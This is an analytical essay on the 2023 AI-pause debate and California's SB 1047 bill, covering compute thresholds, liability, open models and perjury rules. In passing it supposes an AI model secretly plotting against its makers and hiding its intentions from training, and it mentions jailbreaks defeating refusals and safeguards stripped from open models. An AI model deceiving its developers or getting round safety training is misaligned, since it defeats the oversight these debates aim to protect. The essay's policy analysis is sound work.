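Her argument about partial pauses starts from the premise that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered already well aligned. She regarded the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, and in her view they produced little of use and several misleading ideas that were still in circulation.

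She was optimistic about alignment because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network. Parents and teachers have no such access to a child's brain, yet most children turn out reasonably well. She argued that if a model were secretly plotting against its makers, training would almost certainly weaken the plot, because training affects every part of the network and plotting doesn't help the model earn good ratings from people.

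Rafael Harth replied that Belrose had assumed what she needed to prove. He argued that training a chatbot to be polite might teach it to play a nicer character without changing its goals. He added that the failure of earlier theorists didn't show that their successors would do better, since the problem could be very hard. Both points seem right. Access to all the numbers inside a model helps only people who can interpret them, and training doesn't penalize a model for a plot that stays hidden. Belrose's claim about feedback holds up better against the criticism, because even people who expect deception would like to study it in a real system.

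In much of the rest of her post, she forecast what would happen if only some countries paused. Illegal labs would rent computers abroad. The least cautious researchers would move to labs in other countries or work for them remotely. Companies would look for loopholes, such as training models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Safety researchers would have to wait for government permission. As the other countries caught up, pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow, and an overhang is dangerous when a pause ends quickly. She allowed that some of this was probably wrong.

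Manheim called all this a "giant straw man". He said nobody in the debate wanted a few countries to stop for a while and then start again. He had proposed that governments immediately start tracking computing power and enforcing existing laws on AI, while committing to build an international system that could stop dangerous models. Belrose answered that calling a measure a stop-gap doesn't guarantee a permanent solution, and asked what would happen if none came. Her question was fair, because campaigners have to answer for the policy they are likely to get as well as the one they want. But her forecast doesn't weaken the case for tracking computing power and enforcing existing laws, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

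Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40% if a worldwide pause succeeded, compared with a 1 to 2% chance of catastrophe from failed alignment. On those figures, a global pause would add far more risk than it removed, even if it eliminated the danger from AI completely. With Alexander's 20% for AI, the same perfect pause would be worthwhile as long as the chance of tyranny stayed below 20%, if the two outcomes are equally bad. Manheim objected that she hadn't said whether she was imagining a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose replied that she gave some weight to the ordinary treaty but thought enforcement would very probably need global government. She gave no separate estimate for the treaty, which most of her opponents had in mind.

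### Have countries ever given up something this useful?

The longest argument about history was between Manheim and a commenter, Gerald Monroe, under Belrose's post. Monroe thought nuclear weapons proved that a pause was hopeless, because the great powers had built as many as they wanted and signed treaties only when they already had enough to destroy each other. Manheim pointed to the American-Soviet arms agreements and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he said few people had thought plausible when it was proposed. The two men were describing different things a treaty might achieve. Treaties have kept the number of nuclear states small, which gives hope that the countries already leading in AI could agree to keep others out. But they did not stop the first few countries from building the bomb, which is closer to what a pause on frontier AI has to do.

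Monroe then offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested human cloning and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators, but conceded that neither was quite what Monroe meant. CFCs were profitable, but industry had substitutes, though more expensive ones, and advanced AI has no substitute. Cloning, which Grace had also cited, never mattered to the balance of power. The United Nations declaration against cloning that Manheim cited isn't legally binding, though many countries have their own bans.

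Manheim also made a more modest argument, that treaties which fall short usually still do some good. His example was the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which countries renounced war. It didn't prevent the next war, but he thought it had led to a great change, and Alexander judged it "probably net good". Manheim said he could hardly think of a treaty that had backfired. After the debate, in remarks that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, though not impossible. He also accepted Belrose's view that the two sides disagreed mostly about what would happen and hardly at all about values.

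### The pause that never ends

Barnett was unsure whether a short pause would be good or bad, and he worried about getting a long one by accident. He gave a 10 to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He noted that some moratoriums are brief, like the one biologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, but that others lead to lasting restrictions. A 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, which became part of a programme to close all its reactors. Strict rules can have the same effect without a ban, as with American nuclear power, whose capacity had hardly grown since 1990.

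He thought AI was especially likely to go the second way. If companies must prove that a system is safe, and the main fear is that it will hide its intentions, they may not be able to prove it for decades. Compute overhang makes this worse, because a longer pause means a bigger expected jump when it ends, which makes lifting the ban more frightening.

Barnett thought that holding back AI for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive despite most governments' opposition because each haven profits from refusing to cooperate. A country that refused to cooperate on AI might profit far more. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive but prices kept halving every two or three years, chips would return to their original price in about a decade. New algorithms come from small experiments and published papers, so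 stopping them would mean policing what most people regard as free speech.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that chips would keep improving at the old pace. One reader remarked that a tenfold rise in price would remove much of the incentive to develop them, since large profits pay for the progress. Another thought that states would drop the pause rather than accept totalitarianism. That would make the police state much less likely, but the pause would also fail, and a long pause followed by a sudden end was one of the outcomes Barnett feared. Manheim replied that it was foolhardy to refuse to build a stop button just because it might not be needed. Barnett preferred other tools, such as compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems.

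### What Alexander made of it

Alexander thought it was "silly to worry about world dictatorships". In his experience of climate treaties and the United Nations, either countries don't sign global agreements or the agreements don't work. Many ordinary people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expected that to change once the ban interfered with their laptops and gaming computers.

Alexander was less certain that a pause couldn't drag on. He wrote that people a hundred years ago would have said only a very efficient police state could stop Californians from building houses, yet California had more or less managed it. In an email that Astral Codex Ten printed, Barnett replied that the Supreme Court had upheld zoning in 1926 and that critics at the time already feared where it would lead. More importantly, he argued, California can restrict housing whatever other places do, but banning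 AI in the United States achieves nothing if someone trains it in Switzerland. He also accused Alexander of inconsistency for predicting a rise of totalitarianism in a world without AI while dismissing the chance that governments would go to extremes to ban AI.

In reply, Alexander said that a power can exist without anyone expecting governments to use it fully. The United States could legally tax the middle class at 99%, but everyone would be astonished if it did. He was surprised by how easily governments ban things just by making them annoying. When he reasoned step by step about AI, he didn't believe annoying rules could hold it back for decades, but when he looked at the general record he had to say "maybe". Rules might slow chips and algorithms so much that AI never became cheap enough to escape control. He thought this more likely than a global police state, unless an AI did something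 like launching nuclear weapons and governments overreacted. This partly answers the point about Switzerland, since a slowdown in the few countries that make advanced chips would affect every country. He didn't answer the charge of inconsistency, though he could have said that many separate dictatorships are easier to imagine than a single worldwide one.

He was impatient with people who said that China would never agree. He argued that governments could open negotiations and sign only if enough other countries did, so trying would not commit any country to pausing alone. He allowed that this argument would fail only if talks created so much momentum that America signed a bad treaty. This is his most useful contribution to the debate, because it separates whether a treaty is likely from whether it is worth seeking, two questions that the participants kept confusing. He did not mention that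 talks take up diplomats' time and that a rival could use them to stall.

Alexander also noticed how much depended on an unsettled factual question, whether alignment researchers really needed better models. The few he had asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. If that was typical, Belrose's argument about feedback was weak in 2023, and an early pause would have wasted less than the surgical plan assumes. Because he had spoken to so few researchers, he asked for a proper survey.

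### A 20% risk with AI and a 50% risk without it

Alexander hesitated about long pauses because he expected a future without AI to be "short and grim". He put the chance of AI destroying the world at 20%, but he thought there was a better than even chance that without AI, humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years. He considered engineered diseases the most likely cause, followed by stagnation, authoritarian government, mob rule, collapsing birth rates and dysgenics, a supposed genetic decline in traits such as intelligence.

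The two percentages can't be compared directly. One is the risk of building AI at all, whenever that happens, and the other builds up over a century of going without it. A pause swaps a little of the second for, one hopes, a reduction in the first. To see the rate of exchange, suppose that the 50% is spread evenly over the hundred years. The yearly risk *r* then satisfies

(1 − *r*)^100 = 0.5,

which makes *r* about 0.7%. Suppose too that both disasters are equally bad, and that AI, if it goes well, puts an end to the other dangers. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 80%. A pause of *t* years breaks even when

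0.5^(*t*/100) × (1 − new AI risk) = 0.8.

| Length of pause | Chance of other disaster while waiting | AI risk must fall from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| 30 years | 18.8% | 1.5% |

This illustrative calculation is not Alexander's, but it fits his conclusion that short, carefully designed pauses could be well worth having. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay has to cut the risk from AI by only about half a percentage point, which seems a low bar if alignment researchers use the year at all well. A thirty-year delay, the longest he could produce with the forecasting tool, would have to remove nearly all of the risk, and no improvement in safety could make up for a delay of more than about 32 years.

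The assumption of a steady risk probably overstates the danger of long pauses, though, because Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical. If nothing much happens for the first fifty years, a thirty-year pause adds almost no risk by this measure. Treating the disasters as equally bad also biases the calculation against long pauses, because countries can recover from a collapse like Venezuela's, while extinction is permanent. But the calculation favors pauses by ignoring what people alive today would lose by waiting, such as the cures for disease that Barnett hoped AI would bring.

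The 50% figure has little support. One reader checked the links Alexander gave as evidence and found that none came close to showing that civilisation was likely to go backwards. One was about science slowing down, which is not the same as collapse. In another, on birth rates and dysgenics, Alexander had argued that the threats were smaller than some people believed. If the true figure were 10%, the yearly risk would be about 0.1%, and even a thirty-year pause would be worthwhile if it brought the risk from AI below about 17.4%.

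Elmore disputed Alexander's categories, but her more basic objection was that alignment might never succeed. Campaigners like her wanted a long pause partly so that people wouldn't die if alignment proved impossible. In that case, the risk from AI would stay high however long anyone waited, rather than falling from 20% towards zero as research advanced, and the sensible course would be to look for another way out of the dangers that Alexander feared. She thought that his review had treated building AI as the default. Astral Codex Ten printed her email without a reply.

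Alexander ended up willing to consider a regulatory or a surgical pause. He wanted a strong one if its supporters could get other countries to cooperate, and otherwise a weaker one that wouldn't let hostile countries get ahead. This was more cautious than the mutual pause with China that he would defend in 2026. He thought the weaker version might be easier than it sounded, because China had so far only copied American advances and nobody knew whether it could make its own. If China did depend on copying, an American pause would have left it with less to copy, so the American lead would have shrunk by less than a year for each year of the pause.

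## The May 2024 explainer on SB 1047

The proposals Alexander reviewed in October 2023 came from a debate on a web forum. SB 1047 was a bill in the California State Senate, introduced on 7 February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so the law would have applied to most of the industry.

Alexander expected to dislike SB 1047. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he joked that if the state senate declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green. People on Twitter had also told him that the bill would ban open-source AI, or perhaps all AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news, changed Alexander's mind. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Mowshowitz found two real drafting errors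 in a bill he otherwise thought mostly excellent. He had condensed the essay from his *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), in which he tried to answer every objection he had come across. Alexander concluded that SB 1047 was "actually a pretty good bill" and that many opponents were misrepresenting it or simply lying.

Alexander told his readers that they could easily check this by reading the bill themselves. His May explainer describes the 16 April version, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The legislature rewrote several of the disputed passages on 5 June.

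### The three duties

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs or good enough to match a 2024 model of that size. Mowshowitz believed no released model qualified. Alexander listed three duties for developers of covered models.

One requirement was that the developer protect the model against theft, misuse and accidental release before training began. The protection had to suit the risk, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Alexander described this requirement correctly.

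The developer also had to be able to shut the model down promptly. Alexander wrote that this covered only copies in the company's own possession. But the definition covered all copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and that person could be anyone who had downloaded the model. Alexander acknowledged in a note that the wording was a little ambiguous, but he relied on Wiener's office, which had told *Asterisk* that it meant the narrower reading. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, gave the same assurance publicly on 20 May. The narrower reading also makes more sense, because the words about custody would be pointless if the duty covered every copy. The June version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced "a person" with the model's original developer or the operator of a computing cluster.

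Finally, the developer had to test for "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if people could use it to bring about any of these critical harms, and if doing so would be significantly harder without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
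- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be crimes if a human did them
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

Alexander left out the last item, an open-ended category that Mowshowitz had included. That category makes Alexander's claim that the bill was "just about nukes and hacking the power grid" too strong. He also wrote that the item on autonomous crime would apply only if an AI "becomes sentient or something". The bill had no such condition, and an AI agent that committed a crime by accident might have qualified.

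A developer could avoid most of these duties through a "limited duty exemption", which Alexander didn't explain. It could claim one before training if the new model would be no more capable than a model that was already exempt, or than a smaller one that plainly had no hazardous capabilities. Otherwise it had to train the model under the security and shutdown rules, test it, and then claim the exemption if the results allowed. If they didn't, it could release the model only with safeguards against the listed harms. The developer certified its own compliance without needing official approval, and the state's Attorney General could sue if it broke the rules.

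Alexander thought that existing training to make chatbots refuse bad requests would count as a safeguard if it could prevent critical harms. That condition was hard to meet in 2024, because users could get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, called jailbreaks. Mowshowitz advised developers to assume that users would do this, and to find another plan if they were relying on refusals.

### Open models, now and later

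Alexander divided the objections into "dumb" and reasonable ones, and the first dumb one he listed was the claim that the bill banned open-source AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had made that claim in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional the week the bill appeared. Ball relied on a requirement separate from the shutdown rule. A developer without an exemption had to prevent people from using the model, or any altered version of it, to cause a critical harm. No developer can guarantee this when anyone can download and retrain the model's weights.

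Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, objected to the shutdown rule, arguing that developers would be reluctant to build on a model that someone might later switch off (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which compares opponents' claims with later versions of the bill, describes the wording she objected to as partly ambiguous. On the sensible reading of the April version, a developer had no duty to shut down other people's copies. The operators of large computing clusters did need a way to shut models down in an emergency, but only for customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Few businesses running a downloaded model would need that much.

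Alexander was right that the bill did not ban the release of model weights. A company could publish the weights of a model of any size if its tests ruled out hazardous capabilities. But later in the same post he accepted Ball's stronger argument, listing it among the reasonable objections. Once models could help people build nuclear weapons, a developer would have to train them not to, and anyone with the weights could undo that training, so the bill would have ended the open release of such models. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

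Alexander's response was "Sounds . . . good?" He doubted that even committed opponents of AI safety wanted a provably dangerous model in circulation. He also hoped that by then power companies would have better AI to protect the grid, so the open model could no longer do the damage. The definition allowed for this because it depended on what people could bring about with the model.

The more careful critics agreed about the effect but thought it was bad. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* concedes that the bill would ban no existing open model, but says it would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. The signatories pointed out that safety researchers rely on open models for their own work. Jeremy Howard is an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training and fine-tuning behind today's language models. His *SB-1047 will stifle open-source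 AI and decrease safety* (2024) adds that outside experts find problems in open models, and that concentrating control in a few companies creates single points of failure. These are serious drawbacks, but they have to outweigh the danger of a model that can help kill large numbers of people, because the bill restricted open release only when developers could not rule that danger out.

### Small developers and the cost of complying

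Howard also expected fees, audits and lawyers to keep small companies out of the market. He compared an AI model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that if the law holds the makers of such general tools responsible for misuse, only big businesses with legal teams will make them.

Alexander replied that only companies training giant models had to worry. He was right about people who adapt existing models, because the duties fell on the original developer and the bill's definition of "developer" excluded anyone building an application on somebody else's model. But he overstated the point for people who train their own models. As he had explained himself, the bill also covered models that matched the big ones with less computing power. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, pointed out that a startup with a cheaper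 way of equalling the industry leaders would face the same rules they did. Mowshowitz defended this on the grounds that a model's danger depends on what it can do, whatever it cost to train. That is a good reason for the rule, but in giving it he conceded that small companies could be covered.

Critics also complained that the bill didn't name the benchmarks, or standard tests, for judging which models were equally good. Alexander thought this was unavoidable because companies can easily cheat on any benchmark. He expected state officials to give guidance and judges to settle the rest. His concern about cheating was reasonable, but the officials could issue guidance only on the safety duties, not on which models the bill covered. The critics were right that this part was vague, and in June the legislature deleted it and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

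They were right about derivative models too. The bill defined these as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software, with no limit on how much extra training a stranger could add. The AI researcher Quintin Pope observed that someone could turn any open model, however harmless, into a dangerous one and leave the original developer responsible. Alexander thought this would be a weird thing to do, since anyone with tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing power could train their own model. He trusted a judge to say "no, that's stupid", but agreed that the legislature should clarify the wording.

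Mowshowitz considered this the bill's most serious flaw, because it also helped careless companies. A company could start from someone else's weak model, make it far more powerful, and have no duties under the bill. He proposed treating a model as new once someone had used 25% of the original training compute on it, or 10^26 FLOPs if that was less. The June version has a 25% limit.

Alexander put the cost of training a GPT-5-level model at hundreds of millions of dollars and guessed that safety testing would add less than 1%, or a few million dollars at most. He gave no source for the 1%, but he could point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already running similar tests. His figure covers only testing, but the bill also required security against state-backed hackers, a safety plan detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, yearly certificates, and reports of safety incidents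 within 72 hours. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to pay for compliance long before they knew whether their product was viable. Ball feared that the state's fees would become a hidden tax on AI, but the April version of the bill capped them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

Mowshowitz expected the real costs to come from precautions that companies should be taking anyway, and from models they couldn't safely release. No one could tell from the bill how large those costs would be. Alexander had good evidence that the leading labs could afford the tests. He had much less evidence about the cost of security, or about Meta, which he said wasn't doing this kind of testing.

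He also denied that the bill would protect OpenAI from competitors, though he couldn't guess what OpenAI thought of it. OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill on 21 August, which suggests it didn't expect to benefit.

### Jail for honest mistakes

Opponents also warned that developers could go to prison for mistakes. The bill required developers to sign certain certificates under penalty of perjury, including the one claiming an exemption. Ball concluded in Hyperdimensional that anyone who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. In support, From the New World cited the California Senate Appropriations Committee, which had put the extra cost of jailing people for perjury under the bill at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

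Alexander answered from his experience as a doctor. He signs medical leave forms under penalty of perjury, but he doesn't go to jail if his diagnosis is wrong, because perjury means lying on purpose. Brookings confirms that California convicts people of perjury only if they knew their statement was false. The bill also protected developers who made honest mistakes. A developer who wrongly claimed an exemption before training could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until it met the other rules. The committee's estimate concerned people who commit perjury, so it doesn't support the claim about honest mistakes.

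Alexander and Mowshowitz also offered a weaker defence, that prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases. Mowshowitz counted nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. But he broke the number down by federal court district, so it probably leaves out the state courts that would have heard a case under SB 1047. A rarely used penalty can also frighten people who expect an ambitious prosecutor to use it against them, a worry that Brookings acknowledges. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was more careful than Ball. According to its *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities, which was true if the developer did so knowingly.

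### How sure a developer had to be

Alexander's most important mistake was about how safe the bill required a model to be. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that no developer could honestly give the assurance it required, partly because nobody knew how to prevent jailbreaks. Mowshowitz's Q and A reports her view that the state would do better to drop the bill or ban the training of covered models outright. Alexander agreed that nobody could literally prove an AI safe, but said the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance", which he described as a legal term for having jumped through the right number of hoops.

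That phrase applied to the developer's written safety plan, but not to the exemption, which required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later changes by other people. The tests described in the safety plan had to meet this standard too. Excluding a possibility is much harder than giving reasonable assurance. Ball had quoted the exemption's wording in February and asked how a developer could exclude the possibility of an attack on infrastructure when so much depended on how well its owners had secured it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also quoted this wording in its analysis of the bill. Mowshowitz overlooked it when he described the exemption in *Asterisk*, and Alexander followed his description.

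The bill still didn't demand proof, because the standard included the word "reasonably" and a developer who couldn't meet it could release the model with safeguards instead. In June the legislature amended the bill to match Alexander's reading of it. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* records the change to "reasonable assurance", which the amended bill said did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings is right that opponents who kept talking about proof after that were misrepresenting the bill. In May, though, opponents had a better case than Alexander told his readers.

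Alexander had more sympathy for critics of the rule on untrained models. A developer without an exemption couldn't start training if there was an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, might use the model's abilities to cause a critical harm. He didn't see how anyone could know this in advance, and wondered whether the rule just allowed the state to get angry after something had gone wrong. Ball had explained that developers can roughly predict a model's benchmark scores before they train it, but that specific abilities often emerge during training without warning.

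Two other opponents, a16z and the Chamber of Progress, went further, claiming that developers would have to certify a model's safety before training or testing it. Under the April version, developers had to do so only if they wanted an exemption at that early stage.

Alexander missed a better reason for the rule. A model can do harm while still inside the company, as the cyberattacks of summer 2026 showed, and testing a finished model is too late to prevent harm during training. But the bill gave developers little guidance on which risks were unreasonable, and the June version left the rule unchanged.

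### What courts and officials might do with it

Ball had also shown that it can be hard to say what counts as helping with a cyberattack. Posing as the IT director of a wastewater plant, he asked GPT-4 in broken English for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote it, and a hacker would only have had to add a malicious link. Alexander agreed that the bill should be clearer about such cases, though he thought no law would ever be as exact as computer code.

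Ball's example would probably not have counted, because the hacker could have written the email with GPT-4, which was not a covered model. Pope raised a harder case. Online criminals cause about $12.5 billion of damage a year, so if 5% of them used the best open model, they would account for about $625 million, even if the model made no difference to their success. Most of that damage would not involve critical infrastructure, and the bill required the model to make the harm significantly easier. A court would still have had to decide whether the total was a threat of "comparable severity" to the others on the list.

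Alexander answered several objections in much the same way, by saying that officials and judges would use common sense. The week before the post, he had discussed Richard Hanania's book *The Origins of Woke*, which argues that the original Civil Rights Act was clear and limited until courts gradually stretched it into something much stronger. Near the end of the post, he conceded that SB 1047 could also be "excellent or terrible", depending on whether sensible people or idiots interpreted it.

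The bill gave such people a lot of discretion. Besides the open-ended category of harms, it required developers without an exemption to follow all relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. They also had to follow the industry's best practices and take any other measures that were "reasonably necessary". Mowshowitz stressed that the new office couldn't block a model or arrest anyone. But its guidance is close to law if developers must follow it and the Attorney General can sue those who don't.

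Alexander expected the guidance to be good because NIST had just put a founder of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, in charge of AI safety. He also thought the people who designed the existing tests had probably helped write the bill. This reassures only readers who trust those people and expect them to stay in charge. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, written in August, Ball predicted that the office would lack expertise and face pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. He also complained that the bill required developers to meet safety standards that nobody had written yet.

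Alexander defended SB 1047 mainly by arguing that it was clearer than the laws on medicine or aircraft. This is weak praise coming from him, because he has a low opinion of the Food and Drug Administration. He could have made more of the bill's limits. Only the Attorney General could bring a case under it, and a court could issue an injunction only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Bad officials would also have had direct power over only a few companies, though thousands of others build on those companies' models. He decided the risk was worth taking and joined the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in supporting the bill.

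### Three bets

Alexander ended by offering to bet against anyone who disagreed. If the bill passed, he expected that:

- no big AI company would leave California
- Meta would not stop releasing open models in the near term, before AI could make nuclear weapons or hack the power grid
- AI companies would not report spending a large percentage of their budgets on compliance, far beyond what they already spent

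Opponents had predicted trouble on all three points. Ball wrote "hello, Austin!" of the possibility that the law would apply only to companies in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents mainly feared that companies like Meta would close their models and leave startups with nothing to build on. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She noted that Meta had already withheld advanced models from Europe because of its rules.

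The bets would have needed tighter terms. A company that kept its offices in San Francisco but withheld its best model from Californians would have confirmed Lofgren's fear, yet Alexander would still have won. He also didn't say what percentage of the budget counted as "large", or who would decide when AI had become able to make nuclear weapons.

The bets were never settled because Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Even if he had signed it, they would have tested a different law from the one Alexander described. The legislature had by then dropped the criminal penalty for perjury and the limited duty exemption, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed removing in June.

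California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, Wiener's SB 53, but it is a poor substitute for SB 1047 as a test of Alexander's prediction. According to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, SB 53 is less severe than SB 1047 and relies more on self-reporting and transparency. If every big company stays in California under SB 53, that supports the prediction only slightly, because SB 1047 would have given them more reason to leave. If a company left and could show that SB 53 was the reason, that would be strong evidence against it.

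Meta's choices are even harder to interpret. SB 1047 would have made Meta responsible for safeguards that other people could remove. SB 53 is based on disclosure and gives Meta much less legal reason to keep its weights private, so if Meta stopped publishing them under that law, the cause might well be commercial.

SB 53 could provide the best evidence on the cost of compliance. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener says it writes into law voluntary safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. If the companies reported little extra spending, that would support Alexander's claim that they were already doing most of the work, but it wouldn't show how much SB 1047's security and shutdown rules would have cost them.

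## Compute thresholds and liability in SB 1047

SB 1047 put duties only on developers of "covered" models. Some of those duties began before training, when nobody could yet test how dangerous a model was, so legislators used training compute as a proxy.

Wiener explained the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, though its performance on any single task is harder to forecast. The largest models of the time had used about 10^25 FLOPs. Tests suggested that they had no hazardous capabilities yet but showed warning signs, so he thought developers should start testing for such capabilities once models used ten times as much compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

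Wiener's argument supports starting testing at 10^26, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous at that point. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler similarly defended compute thresholds as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that such thresholds would probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

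Under the April version of SB 1047, a model that passed its tests was exempt from most of the duties, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. The legislature removed that exemption in the summer, so developers of covered models had to provide yearly audits and compliance statements even if the tests found nothing. This made it more expensive to cover a harmless model by mistake, so the choice of threshold mattered more.

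### Alexander on a number that ages

The April bill would also have covered models as capable as a 10^26-FLOP model "in 2024". This fixed the standard at 2024's level of ability, so as algorithms improved, the bill would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The committee reported that Wiener meant to remove "in 2024", but the phrase was still in the California Legislature's version of 16 April.

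Critics complained that any fixed compute threshold would eventually stop making sense. In his May explainer for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agreed that 10^26 FLOPs might be trivial in thirty years, within reach of a group of academics or a "scrappy startup". But he saw a danger in raising the threshold automatically as computing got cheaper. If models became unsafe at 10^30 FLOPs, for example, a rising threshold would eventually pass that point and exempt unsafe models. He preferred to keep the threshold fixed until people learned that larger models were safe, and then have the legislature raise it. He considered a failure to do so a problem for thirty years from now, "if we're even around then", and pointed out that legislators had updated California's minimum wage, which started at $0.15 an hour.

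His comparison with the minimum wage is weaker than it looks. Inflation makes a neglected minimum wage less of a burden on employers, while cheaper computing makes a neglected compute threshold a burden on more and more developers. Thirty years is also too generous. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, the historical rate that Belrose cited, and 10^26 FLOPs cost $100 million in 2024, the cost after *t* years is

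$100 million × 2^(−*t*/2.5).

The starting price is approximate. Chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second need about 69 million chip-hours to do 10^26 operations. That costs $100 million at $1.44 per chip-hour and $139 million at $2.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 FLOPs | FLOPs that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| 2034 | $6.25 million | 1.6 × 10^27 |
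| 2054 | about $24,000 | 4.1 × 10^29 |

If the limit stayed fixed at 10^26, a startup that spent $6 million on computing would have a covered model within ten years. By 2054, a developer could reach the limit for the price of a car.

### The $100 million floor

In June, the California Legislature deleted the test for equally capable models and added a minimum cost. The bill now covered only models that used more than 10^26 FLOPs of compute costing more than $100 million at market prices, a figure that would rise only with inflation. The last column of the table therefore shows how much compute a model would need for the law to cover it. The law would not cover the $6 million model of 2034 or the $24,000 model of 2054.

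The floor reassured small companies, because a company would know if it were spending $100 million on computing. It also created the problem that Alexander had described a month earlier. At the rate in the table, $100 million would buy 10^30 FLOPs in about 2057, and after that the floor would exempt some models above his hypothetical danger line.

Better algorithms would make the problem arrive sooner. If the compute needed for a given language-model ability halved every nine months, the rate Barnett cited for computer vision, and hardware also kept getting cheaper, the cost of that ability would halve about every seven months. Matching a model that cost $1 billion to train in 2024 would cost less than $100 million within two years. The deleted test would have covered the newer model whatever it cost to train, as long as it performed as well as a 10^26-FLOP model of 2024.

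Later amendments allowed officials to change the compute figure starting in 2027, but not the dollar figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains why they might need to lower or raise it. Better data and design might make a 10^25-FLOP model dangerous, or 10^26-FLOP models might prove harmless, in which case testing them all would overwhelm the regulator. The committee admitted that if dangerous models came to cost less than $100 million, the legislature might have to pass another law.

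The final bill, preserved in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the state's Government Operations Agency to review the compute threshold every year and a nine-member board to approve any change. This largely answered the complaint that the threshold would become outdated. But the agency could only make the law cover fewer models or restore coverage down to the $100 million floor, so it could not extend the law to models that cost less, whatever the evidence showed.

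### What happened to the measure

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOPs by the estimates in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 if investment went unusually badly or well, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections cover only notable models with their own training run, so variants of the same model don't add to the total. They also take no account of SB 1047's cost floor, which on Belrose's figures would have raised the effective limit to about 2 × 10^26 by early 2027.

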